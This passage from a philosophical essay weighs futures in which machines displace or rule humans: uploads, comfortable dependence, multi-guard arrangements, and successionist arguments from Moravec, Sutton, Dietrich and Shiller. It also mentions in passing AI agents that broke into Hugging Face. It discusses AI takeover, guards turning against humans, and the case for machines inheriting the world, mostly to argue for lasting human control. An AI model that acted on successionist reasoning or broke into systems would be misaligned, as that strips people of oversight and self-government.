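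- **Humans as pets.** Machines house, feed and entertain people, and decide who has children.
- **Uploads made with consent.** Everyone freely chooses a brain scan that destroys the body, and the uploads run the world.
- **Gradual self-modification.** Over many generations, people alter their children until the descendants could no longer have children with anyone alive today.
- **Re-creation.** Everyone dies. A century later, machines make 100,000 new humans from stored genomes.
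- **A small, secure share of power.** A human society governs itself on a small part of the Earth, and no machine can abolish the arrangement alone.

| Case | Living members | Self-sustaining population | Continuity of persons | Control over a shared future | Continuity of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | Yes | Yes, if left alone | Yes, for those admitted | No | Probably |
| Pets | Yes | No | Yes, for those kept | No | Doubtful |
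| Uploads | No | No, though uploads can be copied | Disputed | Yes | Probably, at first |
| Self-modification | Not in the end | Yes, of a new species | Yes | Yes | Depends on how values change |
| Re-creation | Yes, after a gap | Possibly | No | Only if the machines give it to them | Depends on their upbringing |
| Small, secure share | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over their own affairs | Probably |

Someone who cares only about the species will prefer being a pet to being an upload, while someone who cares only about control will prefer being an upload. People keep something under every heading only in the last case.

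### Uploads and personal identity

Critch and Krueger ask whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations of human minds kept running. The answer would matter a great deal to a person about to be uploaded, but they leave the question open because they suspect it makes little difference to most current safety work.

Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine scans his body, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars. Parfit thought people worry too much about whether the replica would be him. He argued that what matters is whether someone in the future will have his memories, character and intentions, linked to his present ones by the right sort of chain, whatever causes the link.

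In Parfit's main argument, surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, because they are two people. But if only one half had survived the operation, he would have counted that as survival. His relation to each patient is just as good when the other half survives too, and the success of both transplants can hardly be as bad as death. So a person can have everything worth wanting in survival even when nobody afterwards is strictly identical to her.

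If Parfit is right, people who agree to become uploads lose little or nothing, provided the uploads are conscious. This is harder to accept in another of his cases, in which the scanner leaves the original person alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. Parfit held that dying while his replica lived on would be about as good as ordinary survival, but a dying person who hears that her upload is doing well will probably still be afraid.

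In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives an argument for and an argument against the view that a person could survive being uploaded to a computer. If a scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed, the upload seems to be somebody else, since the original Dave still exists. Destroying his brain does not seem to turn that other person into Dave. But suppose that surgeons replace 1% of his brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After 100 months he is entirely digital, and it is hard to name the month in which he died. If he survives the slow procedure, it is hard to see why he would not survive a fast one. Chalmers leaves open whether a person would survive sudden uploading, but he is reasonably confident that a person would survive the gradual kind.

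Chalmers also argues that the circuits would be conscious. If Dave's experience faded as the circuits went in, he would still insist that colours were as vivid as ever, because the circuits would produce the same behaviour. He would be badly wrong about his own mind while reasoning well about everything else, which Chalmers finds implausible. If experience did fade, a world of uploads would be a case of normative extinction.

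The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* objects to uploading on other grounds. The roboticist Hans Moravec held that he would survive if the pattern of processes in his head and body survived, and that "the rest is jelly". The essay replies that a person's body is bound up with her sense of who she is. An upload would think much faster, never have to forget anything and want different things, so its relation to the original might at best resemble that between an adult and the baby she once was. This comparison undermines the objection, since nobody thinks that babies die by growing up. But if what matters in survival comes in degrees, as Parfit believed, an upload that gradually becomes different from the original preserves more of what matters than one that is very different from the first day.

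No experiment would show who is right, because an upload would report that it had survived in either case. This makes destructive uploading far more dangerous for a whole species than for one person. If everybody uploaded in the same decade and the pessimistic argument was correct, humanity would have died by mistake. As long as some people decline, a person who is convinced by Parfit's argument can risk her own life on it without risking the species.

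But if the uploads are conscious and psychologically continuous with the people who consented, Critch and Krueger's question has a fairly simple answer. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but its last members would have kept what Parfit thought mattered in survival. Parfit would probably have said that whether "humanity" survived is then an empty question, because no further fact could answer it. People could still disagree about how much the loss of the species mattered. Greenblatt's figures reflect a similar view, since he does not count people who agree to become uploads as dead.

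### Gradual self-modification

In the case of gradual self-modification nobody need die early, and each generation closely resembles the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation keeps 95% of its parents' values. After n generations the share of today's values that remains is

0.95ⁿ

At 25 years per generation, slightly less than half would remain after 350 years, and about a tenth after 1,125 years. Each generation would still be closely connected to the one before it, although the first and last would have little in common. Parfit drew the same distinction within a single life, between direct psychological connections and the overlapping chains they form. An old man may remember almost nothing of being six, but he remembers being forty, and at forty he remembered being twenty.

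In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Bostrom denies that the end of *Homo sapiens* through evolution or self-modification need be a catastrophe "in any sense". He thinks it might be very desirable, depending on what people became.

A large change in values need not break their continuity, so the figure of a tenth may be less alarming than it sounds. A European from the year 1000 would be appalled by how many of her values have disappeared, but few people today would restore serfdom. How the change comes about matters more than its size. People who campaigned against slavery gave reasons that others came to accept. If a company altered children's brains so that they craved its products, the change might be much smaller, but the children would not have made it for reasons of their own.

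Competition could also lead people to a result that none of them wanted. If modified children got all the good jobs, parents might reluctantly modify theirs, and after 40 generations the species would be gone although nobody had voted to end it. Critch and Krueger describe a related possibility, in which people could prevent their extinction at every point but never do. The table gives self-modification a "yes" for control because people could stop, though they might not.

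Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes successors that are transformed humans from machines that people build from scratch and that then displace them. Self-modification produces the first kind and preserves more under the third and fifth criteria, but it doesn't protect people who decline to be modified. Torres expects these people to die out in either case, because they would use resources that their more capable successors wanted and offer nothing in return.

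### Humans re-created after extinction

The bucardo, a wild goat from the Pyrenees, died out in 2000. Scientists cloned it in 2003, but the kid lived for only a few minutes, so the bucardo is sometimes described as the only animal to have gone extinct twice. By Torres's minimal definition, humans would likewise have gone extinct if there were humans at one time and none at a later time. Making new humans afterwards could not undo the extinction, but it would keep it from being terminal.

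The new population of 100,000 would exceed the highest estimate of the number needed for viability. But re-creation would not help the eight billion people who had died. A genome contains no memories, so the new people would not continue anybody's life, any more than a twin born a century late would. That would change if the machines had also stored brain scans and gave the new people the memories of the dead. Parfit's view implies that this could be as good as survival, since he holds that being replicated on Mars could be as good as surviving, and a delay in making the replica would not make it worse.

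The new people would learn about earlier humans only from the machines. Finneron-Burns cites an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from scratch and does not know that any other existed. Frick thinks the species survives but that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. Machines could avoid this by passing on all of human literature, but they could also leave out every book about rebellion without the people they raised noticing.

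### Comfortable dependence

Humans kept on a reservation or as pets are hard cases because they might be happy. The physicist Max Tegmark describes several similar outcomes in *Life 3.0* (2017). Under a "benevolent dictator", an AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve because it has ended poverty and disease and offers many pleasant ways to live. A "protector god" AI intervenes so discreetly that people feel in charge of their lives, and many doubt that it exists. A "zookeeper" AI keeps some humans alive, but they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

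Someone who thinks welfare is all that matters will object only to the zookeeper. She can also point out that most people have little control now. A voter in a country of 100 million has practically no chance of deciding an election, let alone the future of the species. If a machine cured that voter's illnesses, doubled her lifespan and left her free to spend her days as she liked, it would be hard to say what she had lost. On this view, control matters only as a means to good lives, so there is no reason to regret losing it if something else provides them better.

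The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known reply, though he was writing about people, not machines. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices as he pleases, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master may do whatever she likes, but only because he allows it. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and lets her do nearly everything she wants, but under nineteenth-century law he could forbid almost any of it.

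A voter has only a tiny influence, but her position differs from Nora's because no single person can take away her house or forbid her to travel, and an official who tried would have to answer to a court. Pettit also denies that people can make themselves free by charming whoever has power over them. Dogs have benefited greatly from charming humans, but their owners still decide what happens to them.

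Matthew Kramer, another philosopher of freedom, objects that a power nobody will use hardly matters. In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003) he imagines a gentle giant who is strong and clever enough to rule his neighbours but wants only to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant barely reduces their freedom, because he is so unlikely to interfere. A superintelligence whose goals were permanently fixed on leaving people alone would resemble this giant.

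The objection is strong when the giant's character is certain and his neighbours need to worry about only one lifetime, but a species has to worry for much longer. If a kind machine had a 1% chance per century of losing its kindness, the chance that it was still kind would fall to half after about 6,900 years, which is less time than people have been farming. So even someone who cares only about welfare has reason to want some human control, which would help people recover if the machine changed or had misunderstood them from the start. In practice, that person would disagree with Pettit only about a machine whose kindness was guaranteed, and nobody knows how to guarantee it.

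Their views differ most clearly on the protector god case. Its people have high welfare and believe they govern themselves, so they do not even feel dependent. On Pettit's view, they are as unfree as Nora and less aware of it. They also could not correct the machine's mistakes, because they would not know the mistakes were the machine's. That is a serious defect even for someone who cares only about their welfare.

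### Ruling others and governing oneself

Pettit's argument gives people a reason to want control over their own lives, but not over everybody else's. Dominance, in the pessimistic argument, includes deciding what happens to others. Iceland has about 390,000 people, roughly 0.005% of the world's population, and no standing army. Its people decide very little of what happens on Earth but a great deal of what happens in Iceland, and few people would think their lives less meaningful than those of people in a great power. For most of prehistory, no human group dominated more than its surroundings.

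So meaningful survival does not require dominance. Dominance also doesn't guarantee self-government. In the outcome that Tegmark calls an "enslaved god", humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce wealth and technology. Humans would still be the dominant species, but if only a dozen people controlled the machine, everyone else would be subject to their power.

Iceland also shows what a weak society needs to govern itself. In the 1970s it sent patrol boats to keep British trawlers out of waters it claimed for its own fishing. Britain, which had about 250 times as many people, sent warships. But Iceland hosted a base that NATO badly wanted to keep, and it threatened to leave the alliance. In 1976 Britain accepted a fishing limit of 200 nautical miles. Iceland won because a stronger party needed something from it, and because Britain had allies who wanted the quarrel to end.

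In *Republicanism*, Pettit describes two ways to prevent domination. One is reciprocal power, where each party can defend itself or deter others from interfering. The other is constitutional provision, where an authority stops the strong from interfering with the weak and is answerable to those it protects.

Humans could not match superintelligent machines in strength, so reciprocal power would have to come from something the machines wanted and could not easily take or replace. That might work for a while, as with the NATO base. But as we have already seen, such advantages can disappear quickly when machines learn to do without human work.

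Constitutional provision would therefore have to do most of the work, and the authority would need machines to enforce its decisions against other machines. The danger is that the enforcers become the new masters. Spreading the power among several of them could help. Suppose that five independent systems guard the human territory, that any three can overrule the other two, and that each has a 10% chance of turning against humans in a given century. The chance that at least three do so is

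10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or slightly under 1%. If all five came from the same developer and shared the same hidden flaw, they would turn together, and the chance would be 10%, no better than with a single guard. The guards would need different designs and separate sources of power, and people would need some way to dismiss one that misbehaved.

People would also have to be able to judge what the guards were doing. According to Critch and Krueger, successful delegation depends on people being able to comprehend what an AI system will do, instruct it, and regain control when comprehension and instruction fail. A society that could only give instructions would end up approving whatever its AI systems proposed without understanding it.

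A human society would need some say over what its neighbours did, even if it wanted nothing from them. People survive only within narrow limits of temperature, air pressure, radiation and oxygen, while machines can operate on Mars. Even behind perfectly guarded borders, people would die if machine industry elsewhere pushed the atmosphere outside those limits. Self-government would therefore require a veto over changes to the shared environment, and probably over weapons that could reach human territory. This is real power over others, but much less than dominance, because the machines could otherwise build whatever they liked elsewhere.

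Torres thinks it is "totally implausible" that humans would coexist for long with much more capable successors, because the successors would have no reason to keep people who were useless and in the way. This is a good argument against relying on usefulness, but a weaker one against an arrangement that is already in force when the successors become powerful, with guards to uphold it. In many countries, people with severe disabilities keep their legal rights without having to prove that they are useful, though governments have withdrawn such rights in the past, with terrible consequences.

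The size of the human share of the world's resources matters less than whether anyone could take it away. People who held 60% only with a machine's permission could quickly lose everything. With a secure 1%, they could feed themselves, bring up their children and argue about how to live, and they could later decide to change themselves or become uploads. They would have to set up the guards and the veto while they still had the power to insist on them.

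## Whether replacement by machines would be a loss

Successionism is the view that suitable machines should inherit the world, even if humans then cease to exist. Sigal Samuel wrote about its supporters in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In a definition that Torres quotes, she describes them as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. They think it is wrong to hold machines back, or even to align them with human values, because machines could become morally better than people.

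### Machines as children

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave successionism an appealing image by describing intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit its culture instead of its genes. In *Robot* (1999), he added that people should give these children every advantage and bow out when they can no longer contribute.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, makes the same comparison. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He told Jacobin, for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that human understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans".

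Comparing machines to our children is a good argument against treating conscious machines cruelly, but a poor one for letting them replace us. Parents die because they grow old, and their children seldom need them to die. Resisting replacement is not necessarily prejudice, just as a mother who calls the police because her son plans to kill her is not prejudiced against the young. The risks of having a child also fall mainly on the parents, while the builders of a superintelligence would impose the risks on everybody.

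Daniel Faggella, a writer and podcaster on AI, wants humanity to be replaced only by a "worthy successor", a condition that Moravec's image lacks. He means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and experiences. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a blunter remark he made on social media, that "dumb apes forever" would be a "dumbass ending for earth life".

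*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas appeal to people who work on AI because anyone building something that might end humanity has a motive to believe that this would not be so bad. That may well be true, but it doesn't refute the argument for replacement, and critics also have a motive to reject that argument because they don't want to die.

### The argument from human wrongdoing

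The philosopher Eric Dietrich argues in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007) that humans do so much harm that they should build machines to replace themselves and then die out. They are causing a mass extinction of other species, and they rape, murder and abuse one another. Dietrich traces much of this behaviour to evolution, so he doubts that education will cure it. As an example, he says that a stepfather in the home is the best predictor of whether a child will suffer abuse, and he compares this with langur monkeys, among whom a new dominant male kills the infants of the previous one. The machines, which he calls "Homo sapiens 2.0", would have humanity's art, science and best moral theories but not its evolved vices.

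An evolved tendency can still respond to circumstances. Historians estimate that the murder rate in western Europe was at least twenty times higher in the late Middle Ages than now, and human genes have hardly changed since. Dietrich also expected engineers to work out which algorithms govern the human mind and leave the bad ones out of their machines. But developers today mostly train their systems on human writing, which contains plenty of human vice, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not clearly behave better than humans.

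Dietrich spends much of the essay on the worry that such well-behaved machines would be dull. They would be given a finished scientific picture of the world, so they might never feel awe or create art. He replies that philosophical problems, such as why consciousness exists at all, would still make them wonder. Both the worry and his reply assume that the machines have inner lives.

### Shiller's argument

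Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a paper in the journal *Bioethics*, makes the most careful case. It has five premises:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant trait of human ones, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, irrational desires and ageing, so these minds could have much better lives than people do.
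3. The land, energy and effort that sustain humans could do more good if they sustained such minds.
4. We should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations when the cost to us is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity can die out at a comparatively low cost to the people now alive.

He concludes that once such minds are possible, the "good and decent thing" is for humans to engineer their own extinction and leave the resources to them. He does not say whether this is a strict duty.

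Shiller supports premise 4, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, by comparing it with a principle behind most people's view that it would be wrong to wreck the climate for our own profit. Our choices about energy also affect who meets whom and which children are born, so the people who suffer in the hotter world might never have existed in the cooler one. If wrecking the climate is still wrong, it must be because it matters how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller sees no good way to accept this as a reason not to make the future worse while rejecting it as a reason to make the future better.

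The argument depends most heavily on premise 1. On most theories of wellbeing, a machine without experiences has no wellbeing, however cleverly it behaves. Shiller's own principle would count strongly against replacing people with such machines. He does not claim to prove the premise, and he calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine was conscious. But he argues that anyone who relies on this doubt has no answer to the argument if somebody later resolves the doubt.

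Premise 2 could fail even if premise 1 is true, since a conscious machine could be miserable. Shiller assumes that designers will be able to choose what the machines' lives are like. If some hardship makes life better, he says, they can build in exactly the right amount, even including gambling problems. Medicine might improve humans too, but he expects that to be harder than designing something new, and humans would still need food and space.

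He excludes force and suicide, and leaves people free to have natural children. Humanity would dwindle, and the last people would have their artificial offspring for company. If every couple had one child, eight billion people would become fewer than one after 33 generations. But suppose 1% of people, or 80 million, preferred large families, and their descendants did too. With three surviving children per couple, they would number more than eight billion after 12 generations. So unless almost everyone agreed in every generation, a voluntary policy would produce a world with both humans and machines.

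Shiller says in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life to make room for artificial creatures. Some readers will take this as a reason to reconsider premise 4.

### Why a careless process might produce no worthy heirs

Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree with Shiller. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they write that they care about minds of every kind and want humanity to someday build minds that surpass it. But they doubt that developers who hurry will get anything like the machines in Shiller's first two premises.

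A superintelligence might not be conscious, and even if it were, it might not want to fill the universe with other minds that enjoyed their lives. Soares tells a story about an AI that burns every human, and every young alien civilisation it reaches, for fuel. It uses the energy to stage puppet shows across the galaxies, no two of them alike. Nobody watches, because the AI has had itself taken apart to make room for more shows. The shows are extremely complex but worthless, which is Soares's reply to engineers who trust that a complex mind would create something worthwhile.

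Yudkowsky and Soares therefore argue that someone can welcome strange minds without welcoming this one. A person who wants a universe full of different civilisations has good reason not to give all of it to a machine that would prevent other civilisations from arising.

They have not shown that careless training would always end this way, and there is no accepted test for whether a superintelligence is conscious. But the uncertainty is a bigger problem for successionists, because the machines would be worthy heirs only if they were conscious and had good lives. If there is a 50% chance that the machines are conscious, and a 40% chance that conscious machines would have good lives, the chance of both is 20%.

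### Loyalty to one's own kind

Bernard Williams, a leading British moral philosopher, thought that people could refuse to make way for successors even if those successors would have better lives than ours. Grau (2016) explains and defends the argument of Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice" in *A Sensible Speciesism?*.

Williams starts from the claim that nothing matters from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. Humans matter more to us, but not in an absolute sense. Critics such as Peter Singer reply that a property such as consciousness or rationality should count, rather than membership of a species. Williams asks why those properties should count. If they count because we care about them, being human should count too, since we also care about that. If critics say instead that the properties are simply better, they seem to be relying on the universe's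 point of view after all.

Williams then imagines that aliens wiser and kinder than humans arrive and conclude that the universe would be better off without us. Someone who thinks only intelligence and virtue count may find it hard to resist them. Williams thinks loyalty to one's species is an intelligible reason to resist, much like the loyalty of a small people who refuse to let a larger one absorb them. He says the only question left is "Which side are you on?", a line that Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes.

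The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could also treat race as a basic reason that needs no further support. He adds that people can think suffering is bad without believing in any cosmic order. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work. Racists usually offer reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, while people who favour humans usually feel no need to.

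That reply does not settle which loyalties are acceptable, as the lecture notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice"* also point out. Loyalty to family offers some guidance. A father may feed his own children before his neighbour's, but not starve his neighbour's children to give his own dessert. By the same standard, people may refuse to die out for the sake of happier machines, but not torture conscious machines for a small convenience.

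Machines also differ from the animals Williams had in mind. He observed that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves, while other animals never will. A conscious machine could ask why its pain counted for less than ours, and many oppressed people have heard the answer "you are not one of us". Grau himself accepts that a non-human could sometimes have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's. Loyalty to humanity is therefore a good reason to keep a place for humans in the future, but not a good reason to reserve the whole future for them.

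### What people want to continue

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Most people would find this terrible, though it would not shorten their lives. Scheffler suggests that many of their activities would come to seem pointless, such as looking for a cure for cancer that might take a century to find. He concludes that people depend more than they realise on others living after them.

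Machine heirs could fill only part of that role. A mathematician could hope that they would finish her proof, but they would have no use for a cancer researcher's drug. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher uses the idea of a collective afterlife to argue that people should create artificial beings, because human-like lives that continued after ours could make ours more meaningful. That argument supports creating machine heirs, but it gives humans no reason to die out once those heirs exist.

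Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that more happy people would live. Machines could live happy lives too, perhaps using fewer resources, so this reason does not answer Shiller's argument. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth preserving for its own sake.

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen connects Frick's second reason with G. A. Cohen's defence of conserving valuable things. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could exchange it for something somewhat better. For example, a museum would not burn a Vermeer to make room for a slightly finer painting. Shiller replies that a species needs few members to survive, so machines could have nearly everything while a "token number" of humans lived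 in small communities. This reply concedes that humanity need not die out, but leaves open how large a share it should keep.

Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening its end, which would leave our descendants with a possibly tragic choice. But the choice would be theirs, and his argument gives nobody today a reason to end the species for them.

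### People who do not consent

What Torres calls equivalence views hold that the only thing wrong with extinction is how it happens, while "further-loss" views hold that the absence of humans afterwards is also a loss. Finneron-Burns argues for something close to an equivalence view in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), whose abstract appears in barnoldlaw's *Extinction* (2023). She takes a contractualist approach, on which an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably object to any principle that allowed it. People who never exist cannot object, so she doesn't count the lives that extinction would prevent or the loss of civilisation. She does count the suffering, death and psychological trauma of existing people.

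On this view, Shiller's gradual extinction might wrong nobody if everybody was willing and nobody suffered from it, but a takeover that killed eight billion people would wrong all of them, even if the machines were happy afterwards. Sutton does not address this difference when he asks, in a talk that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, whether it would be "so bad" if AIs killed us all, given that humans also succeeded earlier species. Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that people with such views were "playing dice with humanity's future", and that the law should forbid it.

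A vote would not solve the problem, since a majority cannot consent to the deaths of the minority. No vote has been held in any case. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* criticizes AI companies for asking people how to adjust the technology but never whether to build it. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that respondents did not find these visions desirable, even though the visions were of futures in which everything had gone well.

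### Who else wants humans to give way

Torres thinks the label "AI successionism" leaves out most of the people who want something to supplant *Homo sapiens*. Torres says a larger group in Silicon Valley rejects machine heirs built from scratch but wants "posthumans", meaning people who have merged with machines or had their minds uploaded, to run the world. According to Torres, Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued that people can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and has signed up with a company to preserve his brain for uploading. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that digital minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits.

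This correction is useful because a reader who worries only about successionists could miss another route to extinction. But Torres distinguishes creating posthumans from letting them replace everyone else, and admits that a person can favour the first without the second. Even if Torres is right that the second would follow anyway, Altman and Amodei may be mistaken about what would happen without wanting other people to die out.

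Elon Musk's view on replacement by machines is unclear. He once argued with Google co-founder Larry Page, who said that the best kind of intelligence would win and called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many readers took this to mean that machines should replace humanity, though Musk did not say in the post what should happen to humans.

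Many people in the field hold a milder view. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* describes a minority of AI builders as "successionist-lite", because they are indifferent to machines running things or even prefer it. One employee of a large AI company told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that he expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but the only alternative he saw was one he feared more, that everybody would die.

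Critics named this attitude "handoverism" in late 2026, and Zvi discusses the name in *Being Against Handoverism*. He opposes handing control to AI but thinks every plan for building superintelligence either amounts to doing so or is worse. Amodei has denied that people should surrender their free will to AI systems. Handing over power permanently disempowers people if they can never get it back, but those who expect a handover usually hope that humans will live well under the machines. Their view is successionism only if they also think the machines should inherit the world even if that means human extinction.

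### Three futures compared

Suppose the future has 100 units of resources, and ignore what other civilisations might do with them. One unit can support human lives worth 1 or, if Shiller is right, machine lives worth 10. In the last row, humans keep 1% of the resources.

| Future | Value of human lives | Value of machine lives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines without experience | 0 | 0 | 0 |
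| Machines with rich lives, no humans | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both kinds living together | 1 | 990 | 991 |

If total welfare is all that counts, machines with rich lives should have everything, but getting rid of the humans adds only 9 points to the total. Several replies to Shiller raise considerations that could outweigh that gain. Someone who follows Frick might consider the existence of humanity worth more than 9 points. Since that value hardly depends on the number of people, she could also cut their share to 0.1%, which would reduce the gain from removing them to 0.9 points. Someone who follows Williams could give human welfare more than ten times the weight of machine welfare. Anyone who refuses to use force will probably end up with both humans and machines, because some people will go on having children.

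Uncertainty about the machines is another reason to keep humans. Let c be the chance that the machines have the rich lives we hope for, and suppose that otherwise they experience nothing. Without humans, the expected value is 1,000c. If humans remain, and can discover the mistake and take back the resources, it is

991c + 100(1 − c)

which is higher whenever c is below about 92%. If they remain but can neither discover the mistake nor correct it, they still have only their 1 unit, and the limit falls to 10%. Humans are much more valuable as a safeguard if they keep some power over what happens. People could also move from the third future to the second later, if they all chose to, but nobody could come back from extinction to reverse the decision.

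Several things could overturn this ranking. If humans kept half of the resources, the total would fall to 550, and Frick's or Williams's reasons would have to outweigh a loss of 450. Someone who thinks human lives contain more bad than good would see no benefit in the human share. Someone who cares only about humans would prefer a fourth future in which nobody builds machine heirs. Torres's doubts about coexistence also matter, because if it ended in war, there could be no worthwhile lives left, human or machine.

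Humans could also ruin the third future by enslaving conscious machines. If each unit of machine life were then worth −1, the total would be 1 − 99 = −98, which is worse than a universe of machines that feel nothing.
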